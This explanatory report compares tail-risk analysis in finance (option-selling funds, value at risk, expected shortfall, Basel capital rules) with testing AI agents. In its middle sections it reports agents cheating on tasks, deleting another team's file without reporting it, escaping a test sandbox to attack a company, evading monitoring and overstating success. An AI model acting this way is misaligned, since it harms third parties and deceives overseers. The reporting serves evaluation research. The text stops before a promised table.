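# Testing the full range of an AI agent's possible goals and actions: methods compared with trading risk analysis

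## Why an average score can hide rare, costly behaviour

A trading strategy is a rule for which assets to buy and sell, when, and in what amounts. Nobody knows what a strategy will earn tomorrow, so people evaluate it using a distribution, which is the set of possible profits and losses with the probability of each. The mean is the average of those results, weighted by probability. The tail is the end of the distribution that contains the rare and most severe losses. Two strategies can have the same mean and very different tails, so a firm that compares only the means may choose the one that eventually bankrupts it.

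Because extreme losses are rare, even ninety years of market data give little more than a guess at the size of the worst day's fall, though they give a fairly precise estimate of an ordinary day's change. VoxEU's column *Here be dragons* (2017) uses the S&P 500 index of large American companies as an example. In daily records going back to 1928, the index has a volatility (the standard deviation of its daily changes) of 1.1%. If those changes followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, a one-day fall of five standard deviations, or 5.5%, would happen about once in 14,000 years of trading, but on 19 October 1987 the index fell by about 20%.

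An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files, send messages or spend money over many steps. Its results differ from one attempt to the next. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first input to the last action, and a loss is a number for how bad the outcome was, with higher numbers worse. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025), an agent f given an input x produces a random draw (t, y) ~ f(x), where t is the trace of what the agent did and y is its final output. A loss function L assigns a number to each trace, which turns the distribution over traces into a distribution over losses. A developer can then study the tail of the loss distribution with tools that banks use, including value at risk and expected shortfall.

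The comparison with trading is weakest at the step where a trace is converted into a number. A trading loss is already measured in dollars, but when an agent deletes a colleague's file or gives a false account of its work, somebody has to decide how large the loss L should be, and reasonable people may disagree.

### Four sources of spread

Training is one reason why an agent's losses vary. Developers reward good results rather than writing goals into a model, and the same rewards may produce a model that does the work honestly or one that has learned to satisfy whatever checks the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports research published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* examines the same carry-over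 with small invented tasks, each of which explains how the reward is calculated and which commands the model may use. If training has produced a bad goal, every copy of the model has it, so more runs do not average out this source of variation.

Inputs vary too. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that a test may cover thousands of examples, while a model may process billions of queries a day after release. In notes on AI safety reading, Fabien Roger quotes a definition of "black swans" as inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically and are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to turn up after release.

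An agent can produce different results from the same input, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and the software around it usually draws one at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues object in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations look for inputs that produce harmful outputs and disregard the rare outputs that an apparently harmless input can produce. The randomness also affects ordinary scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated whole benchmarks with the same agents and found that scores varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about 36 repeats per agent to detect a one-point improvement reliably. That calculation covers only noise in the average and does not estimate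 how bad the worst output is.

Testing actions separately also misses losses that only their combination produces. Deleting an old file may be harmless, and so may skipping a backup, but an agent that does both can destroy the only copy of something. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) scores the risk of every step in a workflow and plots the size of the loss at each small probability. With four different language models, the curves for its baseline methods rose sharply at the lowest probabilities.

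A test can easily cover one of these sources and hold the rest fixed. Suppose a test asks one trained model ten thousand different questions, once each and without tools. The inputs vary widely, but the test samples only one answer to each question and one outcome of training, and it includes no sequences of actions.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A does $10 of damage in 10% of its runs, and agent B does $10,000 of damage in one run in 10,000. Neither does any harm in its other runs.

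| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per run | $1 | $1 |
| Standard deviation per run | $3 | about $100 |
| Chance that 300 runs show no failure | practically zero | about 97% |
| Expected loss over a million independent runs | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation of that total | about $3,000 | about $100,000 |

The means agree because 0.1 × $10 and 0.0001 × $10,000 both equal $1. For an agent that does damage d with probability p, the variance of a single run is pd² − (pd)². This is 10 − 1 = 9 for A and 10,000 − 1 = 9,999 for B, so the standard deviation is $3 for A and almost exactly $100 for B.

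Suppose a tester runs each agent 300 times. A fails about 30 times, and the tester's estimate of its mean loss will typically be within 20 cents or so of the true value. B has a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 runs without a failure, in which case the tester records an average loss of zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, B fails once and the recorded average is $33. A test of this length cannot produce B's true mean loss of $1, and the usual result makes B look much safer than A.

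Over a million independent runs, A and B will probably have similar total losses. Variances of independent runs add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of runs, here by a factor of 1,000. A's total will be very near $1 million, and B's will most likely be between $800,000 and $1.2 million. An operator that does this many runs and can absorb a $10,000 loss has little reason to prefer A. The mean is still what matters for many small, separate losses that simply add up.

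That holds only if there are many runs and their failures are independent. A small business that uses the agent for 1,000 runs will pay about $1,000 for A's mistakes. With B, it has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying at least $10,000, which it may not have. The failures may also not be independent. For example, B's failure might be triggered by a software update that reaches every copy at once, so that either all of the million runs fail or none do. The expected loss is still $1 million, but the standard deviation rises from $100,000 to $100 million, and the bad case costs $10 billion.

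### What a clean test proves

The tester who saw no failures from B has still learned something, and a short calculation gives the amount. Let p be the unknown failure rate and n the number of independent runs, none of which failed. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rule out every value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

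(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an agent has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The exact expression, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for early drug trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 runs, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. Over repeated use, this method gives a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below the bound.

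So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100, a hundred times B's actual rate. If each failure costs $10,000, the mean loss could be as high as $100 a run. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and B would have only a 5% chance of completing that many without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses similar arithmetic but reaches a more optimistic conclusion, with some justification. At a harm rate of 1%, a test needs 299 prompts, all with harmless responses, to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. AdvBench, a published set of 520 harmful requests, is long enough for that. The paper argues that much safety-relevant behaviour occurs at about this rate, where tests of practical size can establish something. But the number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the harm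 rate, so a few hundred are too few for an agent like B.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the 3/n rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, which applies directly to agents. If a grader overlooks a quiet deletion, the run is recorded as clean, and 3/n then limits only the rate of failures that the grader would have noticed.

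The number of independent trials, n, can be hard to determine. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees no failure. If the randomness of the output decides whether the agent fails, there are 300 trials and the bound is 1%. If the scenario decides it, the ten repeats add nothing, so there are 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 30 and 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined safety results published by AI developers and found several kinds of denominator. One OpenAI result counted repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither count can be used directly as n, and a reader can't calculate a bound from a reported 0% with no denominator.

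The rule also assumes that deployment will resemble the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds for agents on multi-step tasks. It warns that its certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not check, including modelling assumptions and assumptions about carrying results from one setting to another.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates leave open

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark gives 20 models a score for the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Faisal gives further scores of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7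 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be an accident of sampling, and it is useful to a company choosing between those two models for unsupervised work. Comparisons between closer scores are less reliable. The scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. It is hard to tell from the two averages whether Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon.

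A mean over 25 scenarios also hides how the cheating is distributed among them. A model scores 4% if it cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. The first model is a small nuisance everywhere, while the second is safe for most customers but useless for anyone whose work resembles the one bad scenario. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 4.1% but could still cheat in different scenarios. Gray Swan publishes the data for each environment, so a buyer can check where each model cheats.

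*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate test of agents with tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. The paper's explanation is that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. If so, a low average cheating rate may partly reflect easy tasks.

Rates from other tests differ for this and other reasons. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that 37.1%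 of the successes involved cheating. Models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so successful cheating made up about 15% of all attempts. The 37.1% can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's 8.0%, because the tasks, models and denominators all differ.

The cheating rate counts each run as cheating or not, so it doesn't measure how severe the cheating was. According to Faisal, an agent in one of Gray Swan's scenarios had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That counts as cheating, and so does tampering with the program that scores a task, whether or not it harms anyone. Severity varies even more outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging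 Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a better score.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* attempts to measure how severity is distributed across 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of the reports, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. A trader would expect this pattern, in which most cases do little harm and a few do a lot. Nobody verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. The percentages are therefore shares of complaints, and multiplying them by Gray Swan's rates would be meaningless. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, gives rates as a share of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained a severe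 case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of overstating success. These rates still don't measure the financial losses that the behaviour caused.

The argument for testing low-stakes misbehaviour anyway is that it predicts high-stakes misbehaviour. Cawley (2026) makes this claim in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the Anthropic research on models that learned to cheat in training gives it some support. The claim is that a model that cheats when little is at stake is more likely to cheat when more is, but it doesn't specify how much more likely. We can't use a model's 4.1% cheating rate on ordinary tasks to calculate how often it would cheat when $10,000 is at stake.

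### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to test an agent's whole distribution of outcomes, as a trader would, has no evident founding text and no settled name. Researchers have assembled it from finance, reliability engineering and AI testing, often with little contact between the fields. Roger, drawing on Douglas Hubbard's book *The Failure of Risk Management*, similarly observes that actuaries, engineers, traders and management consultants all estimate risk by different methods and are often unaware of one another. In that account, engineers rely mostly on causal models and simulations, while traders rely on statistics alone. Someone who tests an agent by running it many times, with no theory of why it acts as it does, is taking the trader's approach.

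Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that developers usually train for average performance, which can leave the probability of rare, very harmful acts uncontrolled. *Risk aware benchmarking of large language models* borrows most directly from finance, treating a model's scores on many measures as a portfolio of investments. It ranks one model above another if the first has a higher average over its worst cases at every cutoff, such as the worst 1% or the worst 10%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* draws on reliability engineers' methods for bounding a program's failure rate from tests that found no failures. Within machine learning, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) traces training methods that target the worst outcomes back to 2015.

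Banks calculate credit risk by multiplying the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan they would lose and by the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases its account of a single agent's risk on this calculation. Gray Swan's cheating rates would supply only the probability, not the size of the loss. The book also says the comparison is limited because AI agents have no equivalent of a bank's capital, the owners' money it holds to absorb losses larger than it expected.

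## Selling crash insurance: a fund whose test results hid its main risk

A put option is a contract that protects its buyer against a fall in price. A put on a share index has an expiry date and a strike, which is a fixed index level. If the index is below the strike on the expiry date, the seller pays the buyer the difference. Otherwise the seller pays nothing and keeps the premium, the price the buyer paid at the start. A put is out of the money when its strike is below the current index level. Such a put is a kind of crash insurance. It is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it pays a great deal after a large fall.

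Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, built an imaginary hedge fund on this trade in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001). He named it Capital Decimation Partners, gave it $10 million, and used actual market prices to calculate what it would have earned from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund sold puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the index and no more than three months to expiry. It sold as many as its capital allowed under the exchange's collateral rules. The strategy used no research and no forecast of the market's direction.

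### Eight excellent years

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Best month | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

According to the economics blog Econbrowser, $100 million would have grown to $2.7 billion in the fund and to $367 million in the index. The fund made money in all eight years and trailed the index only in 1995. Its worst months were August and September 1998, around the time Russia defaulted on its debt, when it lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. It gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor might well have taken 1998 as evidence that the fund could survive a crisis.

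The Sharpe ratio is a standard measure of return relative to risk. It is the mean return above the safe rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays), divided by the standard deviation of returns:

Sharpe ratio = (mean return − safe rate) / standard deviation.

With a safe rate of about 0.4% a month, the fund's monthly Sharpe ratio is (3.7 − 0.4)/5.8, or 0.57. Over a year, the mean grows by a factor of 12 but the standard deviation only by √12, so the annual ratio is √12 times the monthly one, or 1.97. This is close to Lo's figure of 1.94.

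The arithmetic is right, but it uses only returns that occurred, and the index fell 8.9% in its worst month of those eight years. A loss that is possible but absent from the data adds nothing to the standard deviation. The standard deviation also treats gains and losses alike. The four months from August to November 1998 account for more than half of the fund's variance, and the two good months contribute slightly more than the two bad ones.

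Even if the data included a crash, the Sharpe ratio might not look terrible. If the fund had lost everything in a 97th month, a return of −100%, its average monthly return would still have been about 2.6% and its annual Sharpe ratio about 0.6, although its investors would have had nothing left. The average adds up monthly returns, but an investor's wealth compounds, so a single return of −100% reduces it to zero.

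### What the positions add

On 20 December 1991, with the index at 387.04, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360, expiring in March. Each contract covers 100 units of the index, so the fund collected about $1.06 million by selling 230,000 units at a premium of $4.625 each. By 17 January the index had risen to 418.86 and the put's price had dropped to $1.125 per unit. The fund had made $3.50 per unit, or $805,000 in total, which appears in the record as an 8.1% return for January.

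An analyst who sees only the returns learns that January was a good month. One who sees the position can also calculate the result at any index level S on the expiry date:

profit = 230,000 × [4.625 − max(360 − S, 0)].

| Fall in the index by expiry | Fund's result | Share of its $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$1.06 million | +11% |
| 10% | −$1.62 million | −16% |
| 15% | −$6.07 million | −61% |
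| 20% | −$10.52 million | −105% |

A 20% fall in the index, like the one in October 1987, costs the fund more than it owns. This would be hard to guess from the fund's returns. In August 1998 its percentage loss was about twice the index's, and an analyst who applied that ratio to a 20% fall would predict a loss of about 40%. The true loss is much larger because the fund pays nothing for the first 7% of the fall and the full amount of every point after that.

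The fund might not survive until the expiry date. Put sellers must post collateral (margin), and the amount required rises as the market falls. In October 1992 the index fell by only 2.6%, but the margin on the fund's 2,370 contracts rose to $10.2 million, and its capital could cover only about $8.1 million. It had to cut its position to 1,873 contracts, which meant buying puts back for more than it had sold them for. *Option Strategies*, a study of trades like this one, also finds that margin calls force investors out of their trades just when they are losing money.

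Selling puts can be reasonable. Lo points out that reinsurers also sell protection against catastrophes, but they know what they could lose and hold capital to match. *Option Strategies* goes further and calls the returns a very good deal. It finds that crash risk could justify them only if crashes were implausibly more likely than in the past. That may be right, and selling a small number of puts may be a good investment. But the argument relies on an estimate of how often crashes happen, and there have been few crashes to base it on.

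A list of positions can also fail to show a fund's main risk. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that discloses its holdings in 500 securities every week. In one stock, it held 5,850 shares at a price of $40.25, and 33,013 a week later when the price had dropped to $36.50. When the price recovered, the fund sold shares. It was following a standard recipe for imitating the sale of a put, here on ten million shares with a strike of $25, though its trades looked like bargain hunting. If the price had suddenly dropped by another 20%, the fund would have lost about $240,000 on the shares it held. In a long slide, however, it would have had to keep buying, up to nearly ten million shares. The main risk comes from the rule for changing the holdings, which the weekly reports don't include.

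### Choosing the best of many

Investors usually choose among many strategies, which introduces a separate error. Suppose several managers have no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and their measured ratios after a year differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1. Lo calculates that the best of five will have a measured ratio of 1.16 on average, and the best of 30 a ratio of 2.04, which is higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners. Hedge fund databases have a similar bias because few keep records of funds that closed. According to *Hedge Funds* (Getmansky, Lee and Lo, 2015), 47% of funds never reach their fifth anniversary.

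A single researcher can produce the same effect with backtests, which apply a trading rule to past prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) generated 1,000 daily prices at random, so that no rule could have any real value. They then searched a grid of 8,800 rules, which differed in the day of the month for opening a position, how long to hold it, what loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the rule's true ratio was below zero. The search had found a rule that fit chance patterns in one set of prices, which is called backtest overfitting. They calculate that with five years of data, 45 independent attempts are enough to expect a ratio of 1 from a worthless strategy.

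The effect seems to be large in products that people buy. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) cites a study of American exchange-traded funds launched between 1993 and 2014. The strategies behind those funds beat their benchmarks by about 5% a year in data from before the launch, but roughly matched them afterwards.

Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, describe a common remedy, which is to cut the reported Sharpe ratio in half. Bailey and López de Prado object that this has no scientific basis, and it is easy to see why a fixed discount fails: the inflation depends on how many strategies the researcher tried. Their own method, from *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), has two steps. The first is to calculate a hurdle, SR₀, which is the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

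SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Z, e is about 2.718, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The part in square brackets is 1.57 for 10 trials and 2.53 for 100. The second step compares the observed ratio, SR, with the hurdle:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

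T is the number of returns. The skewness g₃ is negative when the large deviations are mostly losses, and the kurtosis g₄ measures how heavy the tails are (3 for a normal distribution). Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so they must be daily if the returns are daily.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) works through the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The strategy is the best of 100 trials, whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5.

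- The observed ratio is 2.5/√252 = 0.1575 a day.
- The hurdle is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year, or 0.1127 a day.
- The difference times √1,249 is 1.58. Dividing by 1.24, the correction for skewness and kurtosis, gives 1.28, and Z(1.28) is 0.90.

If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the hurdle would be zero and the result would be over 0.9999. A result of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was equal to the hurdle would do at least this well about 10% of the time. The post instead interprets it as a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors.

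The method depends on an honest count of trials, which researchers seldom publish. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tests decision models against the market, kept a ledger. With 545 trials and 139 days of test data, the hurdle for one of its strategies was 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, far above anything the study achieved. (Near-copies of one strategy are not independent trials, so a raw count can make the hurdle too high.)

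None of this would have exposed Capital Decimation Partners. Its monthly returns have a skewness of +0.26, slightly toward gains, because of the recovery in late 1998. Even if it had been the best of 100 worthless strategies that differed only by sampling noise, its deflated Sharpe ratio would be about 0.99. The formula tests whether luck in the search could explain a good average, and it can adjust for heavy tails only as far as they appear in the data.

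### A model chosen for its score

Selection inflates AI test scores in almost the same way. A developer may train many versions of a model, or try many prompts and settings, and release the one with the best score. If 20 versions are equally good and their scores vary by 1.5 percentage points from one test to the next, which is typical of the agent benchmarks in the previous section, the top scorer will score about 2.8 points above its true level on average.

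Selection also weakens the rule of three. Suppose that each of 20 models fails in 1% of runs, and the developer tests each one 300 times. Each model has a 5% chance of finishing its test with no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. The rule would then put that model's failure rate below 1%, even though the developer picked it for its clean result. To account for testing 20 models, the developer can divide the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the upper bound to about 2%.

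AI developers can remedy this by testing the chosen model again on new tasks that played no part in the choice. Investors mostly can't, because they have one market history and must wait for more of it. The new test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps reusing the same tasks after each disappointing result. Machine learning researchers have studied this problem in leaderboards and reused test data since at least 2015. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a paper on automated searches for trading strategies, cites their work alongside the deflated Sharpe ratio.

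A manager allowed to trade options can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio without skill, by giving up rare large gains and accepting rare large losses. Investors who always pick the highest ratio will therefore tend to end up with funds like Lo's. A developer who always picks the highest score has a similar problem if cheating raises scores, as it did in Kouremetis's hacking exercises.

The crash calculation doesn't carry over to AI models. A put's contract specifies its payoff, so anyone with the list of positions can calculate the fund's result at an index level it has never faced. A developer can list all of a model's parameters, but nobody can yet use them to reliably predict what the model would do in an untested situation. Developers can instead run the model in a simulation of the situation, but somebody has to think of that situation first, and two models with different goals may behave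 identically in every test anyone has thought of.

Lo's second fund is a closer comparison than the first. Like the weekly share counts, a log of an agent's actions can be complete and accurate and still fit more than one rule for what happens next. An analyst can recognise the second fund's rule because finance has a precise theory of how to imitate a put, and the trades match it. There is no comparable theory for inferring from a log what an agent would do under conditions it hasn't met.

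## Bank capital rules: from value at risk to expected shortfall

Banks also sell puts and hold many other positions that can lose far more than their recent results suggest. Regulators make each bank hold capital against such losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of supervisors from the main financial centres, writes the international standard for how much capital is needed, and each country has to turn it into law. Since 1996 the standard has let banks calculate this capital with their own models. Those models originally had to produce value at risk, but the committee now requires expected shortfall.

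### Two measures of the same tail

Let X be the loss over a fixed period, with a profit counted as a negative loss, and let c be a confidence level such as 99%. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level that the loss stays within with at least that probability:

VaR = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ c.

A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst fraction a of cases, where a = 1 − c:

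ES = (1/a) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from c to 1.

VaR(u) is the VaR at confidence level u. For a list of equally likely losses, ES is simply the average of the worst fraction a of them, so the integral isn't needed. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 1% of cases, while ES is the average loss in those cases.

VaR therefore stays the same however large the losses beyond it become. For example, a position might earn a small premium on 199 days out of 200 and lose $50 million on the other. Its 99% VaR is a small profit, and would still be a small profit if the rare loss were $5 billion, but its 97.5% ES would rise from about $10 million to about $1 billion. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, by Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, recommends ES when two portfolios have the same VaR but different risks.

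The Basel Committee first proposed the change in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), after the financial crisis had shown that banks held too little capital against trading losses. The second version (2013) gives VaR's failure to capture tail risk as the main reason. It adds that the old rule had encouraged banks to take on such risk, presumably because losses beyond the 99% point did not increase the capital they had to hold.

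At any confidence level, ES is at least as high as VaR. The committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5%, which it expected to capture a broadly similar amount of risk. For a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean loss, and the 97.5% ES is 2.34. The gap is wider when the tail is heavier. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for modelling market returns, the 97.5% ES is about 11% higher than the 99% VaR. The committee also expected ES to give more stable results. In 250 days of data, a 99% VaR depends on the second or third worst day, while a 97.5% ES averages roughly the worst six.

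Before the crisis, banks calculated their risk measure from calm markets, and changing the measure would have done little if they had continued to do so. The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to use the worst 12 months for its current portfolio, chosen from a record that goes back to at least 2007. Many of today's prices have no record that long, so the bank calculates the stressed figure from a smaller set of market variables and scales it up. For example, if the smaller set gives an ES of $40 million under stress and $12 million today, and the full set gives $15 million today, the scaled figure is 40 × 15/12, or $50 million. An AI developer makes a similar decision when choosing an evaluation set, since the tail of results on easy tasks is a poor guide to the tail on hard ones.

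### Where adoption stands in 2026

The committee published the final standard in January 2016. According to BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), supervisors were to implement it by January 2019. Nearly eight years after that deadline, several large financial centres still haven't implemented it. The EU's version is due to apply from 1 January 2027. According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission postponed it because other jurisdictions were making no progress, and the second postponement, in June 2025, was the last the Commission had the power to make.

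The Commission has since worked to soften the rules. Mondo Visione's *EU To Delay FRTB Regulation Amid 'Concerns' Over EU Bank Competitiveness* (2026) reported a plan to use a temporary multiplier to cancel the increase in capital for up to three years. In June 2026 the Commission adopted targeted amendments, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). Britain has delayed its new market-risk framework until 1 January 2028, as Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028* reports. In the United States, regulators were still preparing a revised proposal in January 2026, according to ISDA's *Striking A Pragmatic Balance On EU Market Risk Capital* (2026). Japan and some other Asia-Pacific jurisdictions moved earlier, the trade publication A-Team Insight reports.

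A bank can also avoid running an ES model by using the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the formula. *FRTB implementation* (2026), a briefing from a meeting of risk managers in London, describes the choice between the two approaches as difficult.

### Four axioms, and the one that VaR breaks

There is a second argument for ES, which is older than the crisis and purely mathematical. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Write ρ(X) for the risk of a loss X:

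- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y in every possible outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two positions never creates risk that neither had.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for any h > 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k, so a certain extra loss of k adds exactly k.

VaR has every property except subadditivity. Suppose two independent positions each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. The chance that at least one loses is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and the chance that both do is 0.16%.

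| | Each position | Sum of the two figures | The pair held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% ES | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

Each position avoids a loss 96% of the time, so its 95% VaR is 0. The pair avoids a loss only 92.16% of the time, so its 95% VaR is 100. The worst 5% of cases for one position are the 4% that lose 100 and another 1% that lose nothing, so its ES is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16% that lose 200 and another 4.84% that lose 100, so its ES is (0.32 + 4.84)/0.05 = 103.2.

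Acerbi and Tasche explain that this matters to a regulator, who would like to conclude that a bank holds enough capital if each branch holds enough for its own risk. If VaR set the capital requirement, two branches with one of these positions each would hold no capital, and the bank would have a 7.84% chance of losing at least 100.

ES is subadditive, which can be proved using n equally likely scenarios, with ES as the average loss in the w worst. In the w scenarios that are worst for two positions together, the combined loss is the sum of the first position's losses and the second's. Each position's losses in those scenarios can't add up to more than its own w worst losses. Dividing by w shows that the ES of the two positions together is at most the sum of their separate ES values.

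The proof does not hold for a common shortcut, which calculates ES as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. The shortcut is correct for continuous distributions. But for one position above, the VaR is 0, so every outcome counts and the average is 4. For the pair, the shortcut gives 102, far more than the sum of the parts. The Acerbi and Tasche definition avoids this by counting only as much of the probability at the VaR as is needed to fill the worst 5%. Agents often have a large share of runs with a loss of exactly zero, so the correction matters more for them than for a bank's daily results.

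Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call anything a "risk measure" unless it is coherent. This seems too strict. Doubling a position that is already hard to sell may more than double its risk, which conflicts with positive homogeneity. The committee also doesn't fully rely on the diversification that subadditivity accounts for, because correlations between markets have tended to change in a crisis. It sets the requirement halfway between the ES of the whole portfolio and the sum of separate ES figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit.

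Subadditivity has a further limit for agents, because it applies only to losses that add up, as the losses on two securities do. When one agent's action changes the effect of another action, the combined loss isn't X + Y, and no property of ES can bound it from separate tests. Knight Capital's errors, covered in a later section, are an example.

### Checking the forecast against what happened

A VaR is a forecast, so a regulator can compare it with results. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* defines an exception as a day when the loss exceeds that day's 99% VaR. The bank counts exceptions over 250 trading days, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. A day with no available figure also counts as an exception.

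An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The committee sorts the results into three zones and raises the multiplier in the capital formula as the count goes up. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones, for an accurate model and for models whose "99%" VaR really covers only 98% or 97% of days:

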